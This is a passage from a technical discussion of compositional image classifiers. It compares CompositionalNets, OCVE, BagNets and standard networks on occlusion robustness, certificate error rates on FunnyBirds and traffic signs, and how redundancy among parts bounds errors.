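Scale may help more with occlusion than with new combinations. Vision transformers can remain fairly accurate without any explicit model of parts when half of an image's patches are removed, though the tests of CompositionalNets described here do not include them. On the new FunnyBirds classes, however, 89% to 96% of the joint model's certificates were still wrong when a larger ResNet, a vision transformer or CLIP's image network replaced the small ResNet, while OCVE's error rate stayed below 0.6%. More varied training might have helped, because the models trained on only 40 of the 2,592 possible combinations of part variants, whereas networks in earlier experiments generalised well only after training on most combinations.

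Redundancy is a third possible cause. Wang and colleagues let 45 clusters vote for each vehicle part, and using 10 instead reduced performance by only 7.8%. Many different subsets of the clusters must therefore work nearly as well as the full set. A network that accepts any one of several cues could tolerate occlusion for the same reason, without adding up votes.

Ngo and colleagues show how redundancy and separate parts can work together. Each class other than the one reported is ruled out by some number of the reported parts. Let d be the smallest of these numbers. A certificate can then be wrong only if the system has misread at least d parts. If a system reports five parts and misreads each independently with probability 0.02, the probability of at least one error is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and the probability of at least two is at most 10 × 0.02² = 0.004. In the experiments on FunnyBirds,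 22 of OCVE's 3,529 certificates with d = 1 were wrong, and none of the 1,195 with a higher d were.

The calculation fails if one cause produces several errors, as when a joint model gets both the wing and the tail wrong because of the beak. On traffic signs, all 29 of OCVE's certificates for new signs with d = 2 were wrong. In 16 of them, the same reader had misread both the pictogram and the text.

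The CompositionalNets' resistance to occlusion may also come more from the occluder model than from composition. BagNets combine patches by a regular rule too, but they average the evidence, which puts no limit on how much an occluder can mislead them. Kortylewski and colleagues note that their occluder model is closely related to robust statistics, which limits the influence of extreme measurements. Comparing a CompositionalNet with VGG-16 does not separate the effect of the part templates from that of the occluder model. When the researchers built CompositionalNets on ResNets, they found that some of the robustness came from locating the occluder and some from features that changed little under occlusion.

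Ngo and colleagues made a more direct comparison on distorted pictures of familiar FunnyBirds classes. When they gave OCVE the true outlines of the parts, none of its best-supported certificates were wrong, while an ordinary network was wrong on 21.2% of an equal number of its most confident answers. When OCVE had to find the outlines itself, the error rates were 19.7% for OCVE and 2.3% for the ordinary network. After the researchers matched the training conditions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, so reading the parts separately made no measurable difference to robustness on combinations that both systems already knew.
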